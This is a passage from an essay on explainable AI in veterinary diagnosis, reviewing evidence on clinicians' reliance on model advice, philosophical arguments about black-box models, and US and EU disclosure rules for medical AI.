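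*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of a tool even closer to the cat's kidney software. The tool follows a patient's risk over many visits, lists the most influential measurements and adds a recommendation from a language model. The sixteen clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics who tried it felt more confident and found the work less demanding, but their accuracy stayed about the same.

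Confidence without accuracy is a doubtful benefit. If clinicians feel surer of their wrong diagnoses as well as their right ones, they may take longer to reconsider the wrong ones. (Sixteen people are also too few to rule out a modest change in accuracy.)

### What the reviews add

Advice from models usually helps clinicians. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, found positive results in 76 of 87 studies that compared people working alone with people using a model. Adding explanations to the advice helps much less consistently. Of the 13 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement over unexplained advice, six found no effect and two found harm.

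*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans in three conditions. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. Only the prediction made a significant difference. It had already raised accuracy enough to leave the heat map little room to improve it.

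Counts of studies can mislead because a small study can miss a real effect. The same review judged only eight of its 51 studies to have a low risk of bias. One of the eight was a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM maps as understandable and trustworthy, which shows only that the maps were plausible.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably arises because some explanations let people check the answer and others don't. The factory workers could see a missing component for themselves. A doctor who sees body fat highlighted in red learns something about the model, but must work out alone that the prediction is worthless and then still find the right diagnosis.

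*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, an interview study of cancer staging, reports similar findings. Explanations that pointed to individual lesions let radiologists check each lesion, but not how the model got from the lesions to a stage. Explanations that resembled clinical reasoning earned the most trust but took more mental effort. The resemblance made them plausible, but not necessarily faithful to how the model worked. In the cat's case, the vet can check "the urine is dilute" in a minute with a fresh sample, but can't do the same with a bar showing 20 points for urine.

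The share of wrong advice also varies widely between studies. It was zero in the strep throat study, 10% in the study of radiologists with heat maps and 25% in the comparison of boxes with typical examples. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, half of the predictions came from biased models. An explanation that only made people more likely to follow advice would look good in the first study and poor in the last.

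Seeing bad explanations may also change how people treat good ones. Senoner and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which explanations improved accuracy by only 1.5 points, the same as the gap between Jabbour's two groups when the model was sound. They suggest that participants trusted the sound explanations less because they had also seen biased ones. If so, this smaller improvement may be more realistic for clinicians who have already caught their software making mistakes.

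Expertise seems to matter, but not consistently. Kraft and colleagues cite work in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experienced ones gained no significant benefit. But the radiologists who benefited from heat maps had an average of 13.5 years' experience. In Zhu and colleagues' study, senior clinicians questioned the tool more actively and took slightly longer, while junior ones used it to organise their own analysis. Junior clinicians may need the help more and be less able to notice when it is wrong.

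Time is harder to assess because Senoner and colleagues gave both groups the same limit. Radiologists spent a little over ten seconds on a typical film with or without a heat map, so they may have taken the heat map as reassurance more often than as a reason to look again carefully. Factory workers also took the same time either way, about five seconds a picture, but they caught more errors with the heat map. However, judging a faint shadow in a lung can take much longer than seeing that a component is missing.

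### Deciding before seeing the advice

The best-known remedy for overreliance is cognitive forcing, which means designing the software to slow people down. Hatherley and colleagues suggest, for example, making clinicians wait thirty seconds for the recommendation or record their own judgement before they see it. They also suggest showing several recommendations or explanations instead of one. Kraft and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people often accepted even wrong suggestions unless the interface forced them to think.

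Kraft and colleagues' own study tested something similar with professionals, who had the software from the start in some scoring sessions and only after they had finished scoring in others. Getting the software afterward improved the total counts of arousals, which matter most for diagnosis, but it took longer, and most participants preferred to have the software from the start. It also gave scorers a second look at the recording, which might help even without software, so the gain may not come entirely from deciding first.

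Looking at a film before seeing the advice, without deciding on a diagnosis, doesn't seem to be enough to protect clinicians from wrong advice. In the experiment with boxes and typical examples, physicians had to open the film before the advice appeared, but they did not have to write down a diagnosis first. When the advice was wrong, they got only about a quarter of cases right.

Suppose a vet writes down her own diagnosis for 200 coughing dogs. She gets 85% right on her own, the software gets 90% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 44 dogs, and the software will be right on about 27 of those and the vet on about 17. If she always accepts the software's diagnosis, she ends up with 180 correct diagnoses. If she always keeps her own, she ends up with 170. If she could settle every disagreement correctly, she would have 197.

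An explanation is most useful on the 44 films where the vet and the software disagree. If she records her own answer first, she can identify those films, spend her time on them and move quickly through the other 156. She and the software will both be wrong about three dogs, and no disagreement will alert her to those errors. In practice the number would probably be higher, because films that are hard for a vet are often hard for software too.

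Some remedies take more time than others. A thirty-second wait on each of 20 films adds ten minutes to a vet's day, and she has to wait even when she and the software agree. Writing down "heart normal" takes only a few seconds, but she has to form an opinion every time, so she loses some of the speed that may have been the reason for buying the software.

### From doctors to vets

The clinicians in these experiments all worked in human medicine. The closest veterinary studies didn't test whether explanations change vets' decisions. The trial that Xiao and colleagues describe tested whether a network's results helped vets, and the vets in Dusza and colleagues' survey rated heat maps without making diagnoses.

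The harm from wrong advice is the finding most likely to carry over to vets. It appeared among doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and nothing about veterinary training would obviously prevent it. Vets' ratings of an explanation probably predict its effects no better than doctors' ratings do. An explanation that names something the vet can check should help for the same reason it helped the factory workers.

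The effect sizes are much less likely to carry over to veterinary practice. Software that is right 90% of the time on common breeds might do far worse on a ferret or a borzoi, and the less accurate it is, the less vets gain by following it more often. Many vets also read their own films without specialist training in radiology. They may resemble the less experienced doctors, who gained more from good advice when it was explained and could also be more easily misled by bad advice.

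Vets may instead be too sceptical and make too little use of an accurate network, as they apparently did in the trial that Xiao and colleagues describe. A heat map that simply made them follow the network more would then improve their diagnoses, as long as the network stayed accurate.

Checking a recommendation is also harder in veterinary practice. A doctor who doubts a chest X-ray can often order a CT scan, but a vet usually has to sedate or anaesthetise the animal for one, and the owner has to agree to pay. An explanation that makes clear what to check is of little use if the owner can't afford the check.

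A trial with vets could use existing kinds of software. It would need radiographs of dogs whose hearts had been measured by ultrasound, wrong advice on far more than five of those dogs, and vets willing to diagnose each dog before and after seeing the advice. Researchers could then give the heat maps to a random half of the vets and count how many diagnoses changed in each direction.

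## Whether sound advice needs a known reason

Explanations improve clinicians' decisions only some of the time, and some philosophers think clinicians could often manage without them. Others think a clinician who can't say why a model advised something shouldn't act on the advice. Nearly all of these philosophers write about doctors and human patients, whereas in veterinary practice the owner takes on much of the patient's role.

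### Three problems with unexplained advice

Hatherley and colleagues summarise three problems that the philosopher Maya Krishnan identified in 2020. Each concerns a clinician who can't understand how a model reached its recommendation:

- Justification: she isn't justified in accepting the recommendation.
- Antidiscrimination: she can't detect whether bias or a spurious pattern has distorted it.
- Reconciliation: if she disagrees with it, she can't settle the disagreement rationally.

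(Krishnan is no champion of these arguments. She called her paper *Against Interpretability*.)

A vet should accept a laboratory's creatinine reading even if she doesn't know what chemistry the analyser uses. Requiring her to know how every result was produced would rule out most of medicine. She does need some reason to trust the reading, but the analyser's record on samples of known concentration is enough. The dispute is over whether a model's record also gives her enough reason to trust its advice.

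Developers can also find some kinds of bias without understanding a model. If the kidney model misses 10% of cases in shorthairs and 30% in Persians, they can find the difference by counting missed cases. But counting works only for groups that somebody thinks to compare and that contain enough animals. With a readable model, a person can notice a strange rule without looking for it, as the pneumonia researchers did with asthma. A list of inputs is less helpful, because an input can reflect information that isn't on the list. For example, a cat's insurance status could still affect the model's output through the number of tests in her record.

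Reconciling the vet's judgment with the model's advice is the hardest problem, because how she should respond to a disagreement depends on what information was available to each.

### An owner who disagrees

The cat's owner may not believe the diagnosis. He might ask whether his cat has an overactive thyroid instead, because his neighbour's cat lost weight in the same way and turned out to have one. *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (Ploug and Holm, 2025) lists similar questions that patients could reasonably ask when a model has contributed to a diagnosis. Patients might also ask which alternatives the doctor considered, whether she followed the model's advice, and who developed the model. Ploug and Holm suggest that patients ask such questions because they want to be certain before a big decision, are surprised by the result, or suspect that something is wrong with the process.

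A bar of 32.5 points for creatinine helps with none of these. The surprised owner wants to know why the vet thinks the problem is the kidneys and not the thyroid. A model that predicts only kidney disease doesn't compare the two, so an explanation of its prediction can't include that comparison. The vet can answer him by measuring the cat's thyroid hormone. The suspicious owner may want to know who profits from the software, or may want a second opinion.

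In an earlier chapter, *Right to Contest AI Diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm argued that patients have a right to contest medical decisions made with AI, and that this right should determine how transparent the systems must be. They now conclude that the output of an explanation method will rarely affect a patient's grounds for contesting a diagnosis. These positions are compatible, because a patient who wants to object mostly needs information about the evidence, the alternatives and the testing.

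Ploug and Holm wrongly say that current explanation methods describe only how a system classifies cases in general. LIME and SHAP explain individual results. But the owner's complaint still holds, because explaining why this cat got 70% doesn't explain why she doesn't have thyroid disease.

Information about inputs helps most when the record is wrong. Ploug and Holm imagine a patient who is told that a certain test affects the model's output and knows he never had it. Focus group participants in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* wanted to be able to correct a system in this way. A cat's owner could also correct the software if it had filled in a result for a urine test the cat never had.

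### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

Philosophers who defend unexplained advice often compare models to drugs, arguing that good results should be enough to justify using either. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. Hardly anyone thinks they should have waited for an explanation before prescribing these drugs.

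Doctors have also made serious mistakes when they had a reason for a treatment. Surgeons long removed far more than the tumour from women with breast cancer because they believed that taking out as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning, but trials eventually showed that this was false. Researchers expected high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped a large trial early when those taking the supplements developed more of it. When doctors understand a disease poorly, counting how many patients got better can be a more useful guide to treatment than a plausible reason.

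Critics have called the preference for readable models over more accurate ones a "lethal prejudice" because they think it costs lives. In *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply that clinicians may prefer a readable system to a more accurate black box, and that designers should take this into account.

An accurate model is no use if people ignore it. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a model that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. It was faster and more sensitive than the dispatchers. In a randomised trial, however, dispatchers who received its alerts didn't identify significantly more cardiac arrests than those who didn't. Hildt suspects that the lack of explanations played a part, though nobody has studied the dispatchers' reasons,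 and frequent false alarms could also account for the result. This is a practical reason to provide explanations, but it doesn't show that the dispatchers would have been wrong to trust the alerts without them.

The drug comparison assumes that somebody has tested the model as thoroughly as a drug. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues compare medical AI to a "credence good", which people use because they trust somebody else's judgement of it. Many doctors don't know the details of the trials behind a drug, but they know that a regulator approved it and that other experts monitor it. The article reports that for most medical AI devices cleared in the United States, manufacturers only had to show that the device was substantially equivalent to a product already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. Veterinary software has no general approval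 requirement. The comparison therefore supports testing veterinary models more than it supports trusting the ones now on sale.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that aspirin's mechanism stays the same over time, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. A maker can prevent this by locking the model, so that the same input always gives the same output. But even a locked model can go wrong when the world changes. Véliz and colleagues imagine a model that correctly treats living near a toxic factory as a sign of more serious cancer. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the model may overestimate how serious cancer is in people from that postcode.

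A known reason would help here. A doctor who could see that the postcode had raised the estimate, and who knew that the factory had closed, could discount the estimate immediately. Without the reason, somebody would have to notice a pattern in years of results. That pattern might never appear, because a patient who had an unnecessary operation looks just like one whom the operation cured.

Aspirin shows how knowing the reason a treatment works can help when it is given to new kinds of patients. Cats clear aspirin from the body much more slowly than dogs do, so a dosing schedule that suits a dog can poison a cat. Trials in dogs could not have revealed this, but someone who knew how the body clears aspirin, and that cats are poor at that step, would have had reason for caution before any cat took it. A vet faces a similar problem when her kidney model was tested on shorthairs and her patient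 is a Persian. She can wait for a test on Persians, which may never happen, or she can ask what the model relies on and whether Persians differ in that respect.

A laboratory test is a closer comparison than a drug. The vet can't describe the chemistry of a creatinine test, but she knows that it measures creatinine and that dehydration and heavy muscle can raise the result. Most of her skill in using the test is knowing when its result is misleading. A black-box model that outputs only "70%" gives her a result without that knowledge.

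### When a reliable process is enough

Durán and Jongsma (2021) give the most developed defence of black boxes, which they call computational reliabilism, in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* They argue that a person can be justified in believing a model's results without anyone seeing inside it, as long as the model is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. For example, if a black box reliably calculates chemotherapy doses, medical staff are justified in believing that a dose it produces is right.

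Somebody still has to establish that it is reliable. Durán and Jongsma adopt four indicators, which Durán and a colleague first proposed for computer simulations. For the kidney model they would look something like this:

- Verification and validation: the developers compare its output with known solutions and with real cats whose diagnosis is certain.
- Robustness analysis: they check that a result doesn't depend on some accident of how they built the model.
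- A history of successful and unsuccessful use, in this system and in others built by similar methods.
- Expert knowledge: specialists in kidney disease assess its results.

Using expert knowledge to judge a model requires care, because an expert who approves only the results she agrees with will reject the model whenever it is right and she is wrong.

Durán and Jongsma also criticise the alternative, which is to explain a black box with a second program that displays the first one's workings, for example as a heat map. They argue that the user can't survey the second program either, so the same problem remains. This is a fair warning about attractive pictures, and some heat maps did fail when researchers scrambled the networks behind them. But the argument is too broad. LIME is a short published procedure that a competent programmer can follow, and researchers can measure how well its simple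 model fits the black box near a particular case. The argument also doesn't apply to a points score, which needs no second program. Durán and Jongsma respond that insisting on readable models might defeat the purpose of having AI, but this is hard to reconcile with how well such models do on tables of blood results.

The article also isn't entirely consistent about transparency. Véliz and colleagues noticed that it says reliability doesn't require transparency, but later calls transparency necessary, though not sufficient.

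The bigger difficulty is deciding which group of patients the reliability figure should cover. Suppose the kidney model is right about 90% of all cats but only 60% of elderly Persians. An elderly Persian belongs to both groups, so either figure could describe the reliability of the process that produced her result. Philosophers call this the generality problem. The smallest relevant group seems best, but it may contain too few cats to estimate reliability. The clinic may have seen only four elderly Persians with dilute urine, for example. Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability varies from place to place. They give the example of Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for recommending cancer treatments, whose reliability differed between Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and a hospital in Copenhagen.

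Understanding the model can help the vet choose which group of animals to check its record in. If the model relies mainly on creatinine, she should check its record in animals with unusual muscle mass and can ignore coat colour. Grote treats opacity as a problem only so far as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works in new settings or to help clinicians decide well with it. On that view, reasons matter most when the model's record doesn't clearly cover the patient.

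Durán and Jongsma don't claim that a justified belief justifies acting on it. They describe a model that detects a raised risk of a dangerous blood infection in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects, and both groups could say they were putting safety first. Similarly, even when an old cat's raised risk of kidney disease is beyond doubt, the vet and the owner still have to decide whether a diet the cat hates is worth it.

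This division between facts for the model and values for people no longer holds when the model's output is a recommendation. Véliz and colleagues imagine a black box that recommends a course of chemotherapy. Neither doctor nor patient can tell what judgments about acceptable pain or the worth of an extra year of life are built into the recommendation. A veterinary model trained on past owners' choices could likewise reflect their views on cost and euthanasia. A developer can avoid much of this problem by having the model report a probability and letting the vet decide what probability is high enough to act on.

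### Are approximate explanations worth having?

Babic and colleagues accept readable models but object to post hoc explanations, which they think give clinicians "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the model better. They add that changing a few pixels may produce a quite different explanation, and that an approximate explanation can make it harder to find the source of a mistake.

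Hatherley and colleagues defend these explanations, partly by comparing them to the simplified models that scientists use. Vets use such models too. Many dose calculations treat an animal's body as a single tank of fluid in which the drug mixes instantly. No animal is like that, but the doses are usually good enough.

This comparison is helpful up to a point. Pharmacologists know where the single-tank model fails, such as with drugs that seep slowly into fat, and they use a better model for those. A vet looking at a SHAP chart has no list of the cases in which it misleads. Babic and colleagues go too far if they mean that an approximation can never produce understanding. But an approximation is much safer when its user knows how far off it can be, and explanation software seldom shows the size of the possible error.

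Another part of the defence is that post hoc explanations can help clinicians justify their decisions when combined with what Theunissen and Browning call institutional explanations. These cover who designed the system, what they did to avoid bias, and how they worked with the people who use it. Hatherley and colleagues would add the system's reliability, its training data, its strengths and weaknesses, and the unusual cases in which it fails. All this would give a vet good grounds for following the advice, but it is less clear that the post hoc explanation adds much, since the grounds would be nearly as good without it.

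An unfaithful explanation can support a vet's present decision but mislead her when she plans her next step. In a note, Hatherley and colleagues describe a manager who rejects a proposal and says there is no money for it. That is true, and a good justification, but he really objects because the change would affect his own role, and he would still say no if money turned up. Now suppose the software gives high creatinine as the reason for the cat's 70%, when the output really came from the words "probable kidney disease" in an old letter. The creatinine is high, so the vet has a good reason to suspect kidney disease today. But if she gives the cat fluids and a repeat test is normal, the software may still output 70%, and she won't know why.

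Hatherley and colleagues conclude that the black box problem is a collection of separate problems that no single tool could solve. That seems right. Much of the disagreement with Babic and colleagues comes from judging explanations by whether they solve the hardest of these problems, understanding how the model works internally.

### Colleagues also explain themselves afterwards

People are often wrong about their own reasons. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, but none gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. If a vet also partly reconstructs her reasons for a diagnosis afterwards, it may seem unfair to demand better explanations from software. Hatherley and colleagues make this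 argument, and add that human explanations can also be biased and encourage overconfidence.

The usual reply is that a colleague can be questioned and held responsible. Questioning can prompt her to check again, even though it doesn't reveal what really led to her advice. If someone asks whether she considered the thyroid, she can go back to the cat, feel its neck and change her mind. She may be mistaken about what swayed her, but she can usually say which results she had read, which matters a lot when two opinions conflict.

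A language-model assistant can also answer questions, and it sometimes corrects itself. But it does not examine the cat, and its account of which parts of the record mattered may be no more faithful than its first answer.

Responsibility is a smaller difference between a model and a colleague than it looks. Durán and Jongsma note that doctors already answer for their use of machines they can't fully explain, such as MRI scanners. A vet can answer for her use of a model in the same way. But the model has no stake of its own. A colleague who gives careless advice risks her reputation and perhaps her licence, so other vets have some reason to expect care from her. A maker that had to pay for its software's mistakes would have a similar incentive to be careful.

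Vets also know roughly how good their colleagues are. Clinicians who detect skin cancer, interviewed for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, said they sometimes used AI as a second opinion when they were unsure. They disagreed about whether this was like asking someone more expert, a peer or a less expert colleague. Someone who doesn't know how expert an adviser is can't tell how much to change their own opinion when the adviser disagrees.

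### When the vet and the alert disagree

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma describe three options that other writers have suggested for when a clinician and a system disagree. The clinician can defer to the system, overrule it or ask for a second human opinion. If the vet knows how reliable the system is, she can also calculate a compromise.

Suppose she examines another old cat before anyone has taken blood. From the cat's history and the feel of her kidneys, the vet puts the risk of kidney disease at 20%. The software then analyses the blood and raises an alert. The maker reports that 90% of cats with the disease trigger the alert (its sensitivity) and 85% of cats without it don't (its specificity). So 15% of healthy cats trigger it, and an alert is 90/15 = 6 times as likely in a cat with the disease as in a cat without it. This number is the likelihood ratio, and the rule is

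odds after the alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

A risk of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 6 gives odds of 1.5, which is a risk of 60%. The vet should move from thinking the disease unlikely to thinking it somewhat more likely than not, and test the urine rather than defer completely to the alert or overrule it.

The result depends heavily on specificity. Suppose healthy cats of this breed are muscular and often have high creatinine, so specificity for them is only 70%. The likelihood ratio falls to 90/30 = 3, the odds to 0.75 and the risk to about 43%. If the vet treats only when the risk is above 50%, the breed alone changes her decision.

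She may also not know the specificity precisely. If the 70% comes from 20 healthy cats of the breed, six of which triggered the alert, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 86%, which would put the risk between 30% and 61%.

The vet can do these sums without an explanation of the alert, but only if the alert is new evidence. Suppose she had already seen that the cat's creatinine was slightly high when she estimated the risk at 20%, and the software raises an alert whenever creatinine is above 140 micromoles per litre. Multiplying by 6 would then count the same blood test twice. Every cat with this reading triggers the alert, ill or healthy, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the risk is still 20%.

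The ratio she needs is

P(alert | disease, what she already knows) / P(alert | no disease, what she already knows)

where P means probability and the line means "given". Usually the model has some information that the vet has used and some that she hasn't. If it also takes the urine result, which she hasn't seen, perhaps 95% of diseased cats with this creatinine would trigger the alert, and 60% of healthy ones. The ratio is then about 1.6, and the risk rises only to about 28%.

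A maker can't publish this ratio for every combination of facts that a vet might already have, so she has to estimate it, which requires knowing what the model used. She can ignore the alert if its only input is a test she has already taken into account, but she should take it more seriously if the model used five years of weights that she never looked at. Knowing the inputs also helps her see what the model left out. If she can see that the cat is dehydrated, and dehydration isn't among the inputs, she knows that a dehydrated but otherwise healthy cat could easily trigger the alert.

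In the worst case, the vet mistakes her own suspicion for independent evidence. She orders a kidney test because she suspects the disease, the model raises an alert because she ordered it, and she becomes more confident. Her typed notes could have the same effect. She could not detect this from the model's sensitivity and specificity alone.

Agreement can mislead her for the same reason. In the Copenhagen trial, the model and the dispatchers worked from the same calls and, according to Hildt, missed the same patients, although the model missed fewer. If both thought a call wasn't a cardiac arrest, their agreement was less reassuring than it seemed. A second vet who reads the same blood results isn't an independent source either.

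A list of inputs in the manual is enough for the vet when a model has only three, but it is nearly useless when the model takes the whole record, because the record contains almost everything she knows about the animal. She would need to know which parts of the record produced this particular alert, which is a good reason to want attributions, as long as they are faithful.

### Which "why" each argument needs

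Krishnan's justification problem, the drug comparison and Durán and Jongsma's reliabilism all concern the action question, or at least the part about whether to believe the output. The defenders of black boxes have the stronger argument there, provided that somebody has tested the model on animals like the patient. But they have no answer to the reconciliation problem when the vet and the model share evidence. Resolving that problem requires an answer to the input question, as does addressing much of the worry about bias. The owner who suspects a thyroid problem is asking the disease question, which the vet has to answer by examining the cat.

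Babic and colleagues fault post hoc explanations mainly for failing to show how the model computed its output. Hatherley and colleagues largely agree that they fail at this, but defend them for what they can show about the inputs and how changing those inputs would change the output. A vet can usually make a single diagnosis without knowing how the model computed its advice. Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides and found a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

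Babic and colleagues think the computation itself matters when a hospital has too few dialysis machines and a model uses predictions of kidney damage to decide which patients are eligible. They would use a readable model there, even if it were less accurate, and would fix and disclose the procedure in advance, because the patients are owed a fair process. A charity clinic that could afford to treat only ten of thirty cats would owe the owners the same. The owner of a cat that was turned away could reasonably ask whether the model had ranked the cats by need, age or chance of recovery, and he couldn't learn that from a high accuracy figure.

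## What a clinician can ask of the maker, and what the rules require

A clinician knows only what a model's maker chooses to tell her about the data that went into the model and how it was tested, unless a law or contract requires the maker to disclose more. Almost all the law on such disclosure concerns human medicine.

### An exemption for software that shows its basis

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, which brings it under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress has exempted some software for health professionals, on four conditions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 29 January, explains how it interprets them:

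1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns of repeated measurements from a sensor.
2. It works from medical information, such as test results in the patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports the professional's judgement and doesn't replace or direct it.
4. It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely mainly on them.

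Software that fails any of the four conditions is a device, so a program that reads chest radiographs is a device however good its explanations are. The same goes for software that analyses data from most sensors. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern, which fails the first condition. Software that analysed a stomach sensor's reading every ten minutes, as is done for cows, would also fail if it were used for human patients. A human version of the kidney model would probably pass the first condition because it uses separate laboratory results, though FDA accepts that there is a continuum between a single sample and a constant stream.

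Despite the third condition, FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, as long as only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples include a program that predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicted trouble within the next 24 hours, FDA would regulate it, because a doctor who has to act that quickly has no time to review the prediction.

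The fourth condition is the one about explanation. To meet it, FDA recommends that the maker provide:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good they must be
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested it, with enough about the data for a doctor to judge whether it resembles her own patients
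- for each patient, the relevant facts and anything missing, corrupted or unexpected

The FDA wants this "regardless of the complexity of the software and whether or not it is proprietary". The guidance isn't binding, and a maker can meet the condition another way.

One of FDA's examples of software that passes lists treatment options for people with end-stage kidney disease. It names the practice guidelines it follows, describes how the patient's details match their criteria, and reports any expected information missing from the record, so a doctor can check every step. The maker can do this easily because the software essentially looks things up in a guideline.

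An example that fails is closer to the models that worry people. The software goes through a woman's medical record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. The maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and states clearly who should use it and for which patients. FDA still treats it as a device because the maker doesn't adequately disclose which information the software takes from the record, and doesn't say whether the test data were independent of the training data or how the cases divided by site, breast density and ethnicity. Doctors also can't find out which "key variables" influenced the recommendations.

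The maker could fix the first two faults for any model, however complex, by publishing what it already knows. Naming the key variables is harder, because for a large network the maker has to rely on attributions. The guidance sets no test of whether the named variables drove the output, so a reviewer might accept a plausible list as readily as a faithful one.

The exemption also creates an odd incentive, because a maker that explains its software well enough can avoid having FDA review how well the software works. That would be reasonable if doctors usually rejected bad advice when they could see its basis, but in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment they mostly didn't, even when the heat map highlighted body fat. FDA excludes time-critical software from the exemption partly because of automation bias, its term for over-relying on an automated suggestion, but this also happens when there is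 plenty of time.

### Model cards, required and then dropped

A second set of American rules dealt with disclosure more directly. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic record systems, required developers to provide the information found in a model card for predictive tools, including what a model is for, what data its developers used and how well it performed. Developers had to comply from 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the duty applied only to tools supplied as part of certified software.

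The required details included the tool's intended use, its intended patients and users, its known risks, and its training data and inputs. Developers also had to disclose how they had carried out external validation, which means testing the tool on patients from places or times not used in building it. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the resulting disclosure to a nutrition label.

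ONC has now abolished the duty. Its final rule, HTI-5, appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, just under two years after compliance began. The rule also ends a related requirement for developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

Healthcare Dive reports that when ONC proposed the change in December 2025, it said there was no public evidence that the cards had improved patient care, for example by removing poor algorithms or prompting tests on local data. In the final rule, ONC also cited developers' reports that most clinical users didn't engage with the information, according to the National Law Review. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) describes ONC's broader argument that many certification requirements no longer improve products and divert developers from innovation.

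The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement, as TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, objected that without model cards, hospitals and clinics would find it much harder to meet their legal duty to make sure their tools don't discriminate between patients. Hospitals and clinics also complained that the burden of vetting AI would now fall on them, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC backed down on many of its other proposed cuts, removing 14 of its 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed, but it still dropped the model card requirement. It has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

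ONC's reasons seem weak to me. Developers had been under the duty for only a year when ONC proposed ending it, which left little time to collect evidence about patient care. The companies that had to write the cards reported that clinicians ignored them. That may well be true, but a card gives the same information for every patient, so a doctor has little reason to open it during a consultation. It is most useful to whoever chooses the software, and that person may need to read it only once.

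American hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. Vets have never had anything else to rely on.

### The European rules

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act deal with explanation. Article 13 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include much medical software. Makers must design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe any features that help to explain the output, but only "where applicable", so the Act allows systems that have few such features.

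Under Article 86, a person who believes that a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only to uses listed in one of the Act's annexes. They include sorting emergency patients by urgency and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare, but not ordinary diagnosis, such as identifying kidney disease. Even where the right applies, an organisation could satisfy it without describing how the model computed its output.

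These duties are not yet in full force. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses on that list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect until those rules take effect.

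### Whether any of this covers animals

Very little of this regulation applies to veterinary software. EU law defines medical devices as products for human beings, and the uses listed in the AI Act's annex concern people, so kidney software for cats would normally fall outside both. ONC's certification programme matters to American doctors because Medicare, the public insurance scheme, pays them less if they don't use certified records, but vets don't bill Medicare.

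FDA's position is less simple. The statute's definition of a device does include products for animals, and the agency can act against a veterinary device that is unsafe or misleadingly labelled. But nobody has to get approval before selling one. Brundage (2026), in *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure*, confirms that North America has no federal premarket approval requirement for veterinary AI, and that makers have no federal duty to publish performance data. The exemption for software that shows its basis therefore offers a veterinary maker hardly anything, since there is no review to escape. (FDA's guidance also gives a long list of the health professionals it has in mind, from nurses to speech therapists. The list is open-ended, but vets aren't on it.)

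Existing regulation applies to the person using the software. American state boards license vets, not companies, so a board can discipline a vet for relying carelessly on a model but can't take a licence away from the firm that sold it. Brundage contrasts using a model with consulting a specialist radiologist, who shares professional responsibility for the advice. He concludes that a vet who uses a model takes on full liability for a decision she didn't make and can't explain. That may be too strong, because an owner or a vet could still try to sue the maker over a defective product. But an unhappy owner would complain about the vet first.

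### What veterinary bodies have asked for

The BVA's policy position, publicised in January 2026, contains eight general principles, including that AI should support vets and not replace them. It also has a pyramid that sorts uses of AI into minimal, moderate, high and unacceptable risk. Webb reports that the BVA wants international standards for explainability and governance, and established regulators to lead the oversight of AI in the UK. The BVA can ask others for these things, but it can't compel a maker to do anything.

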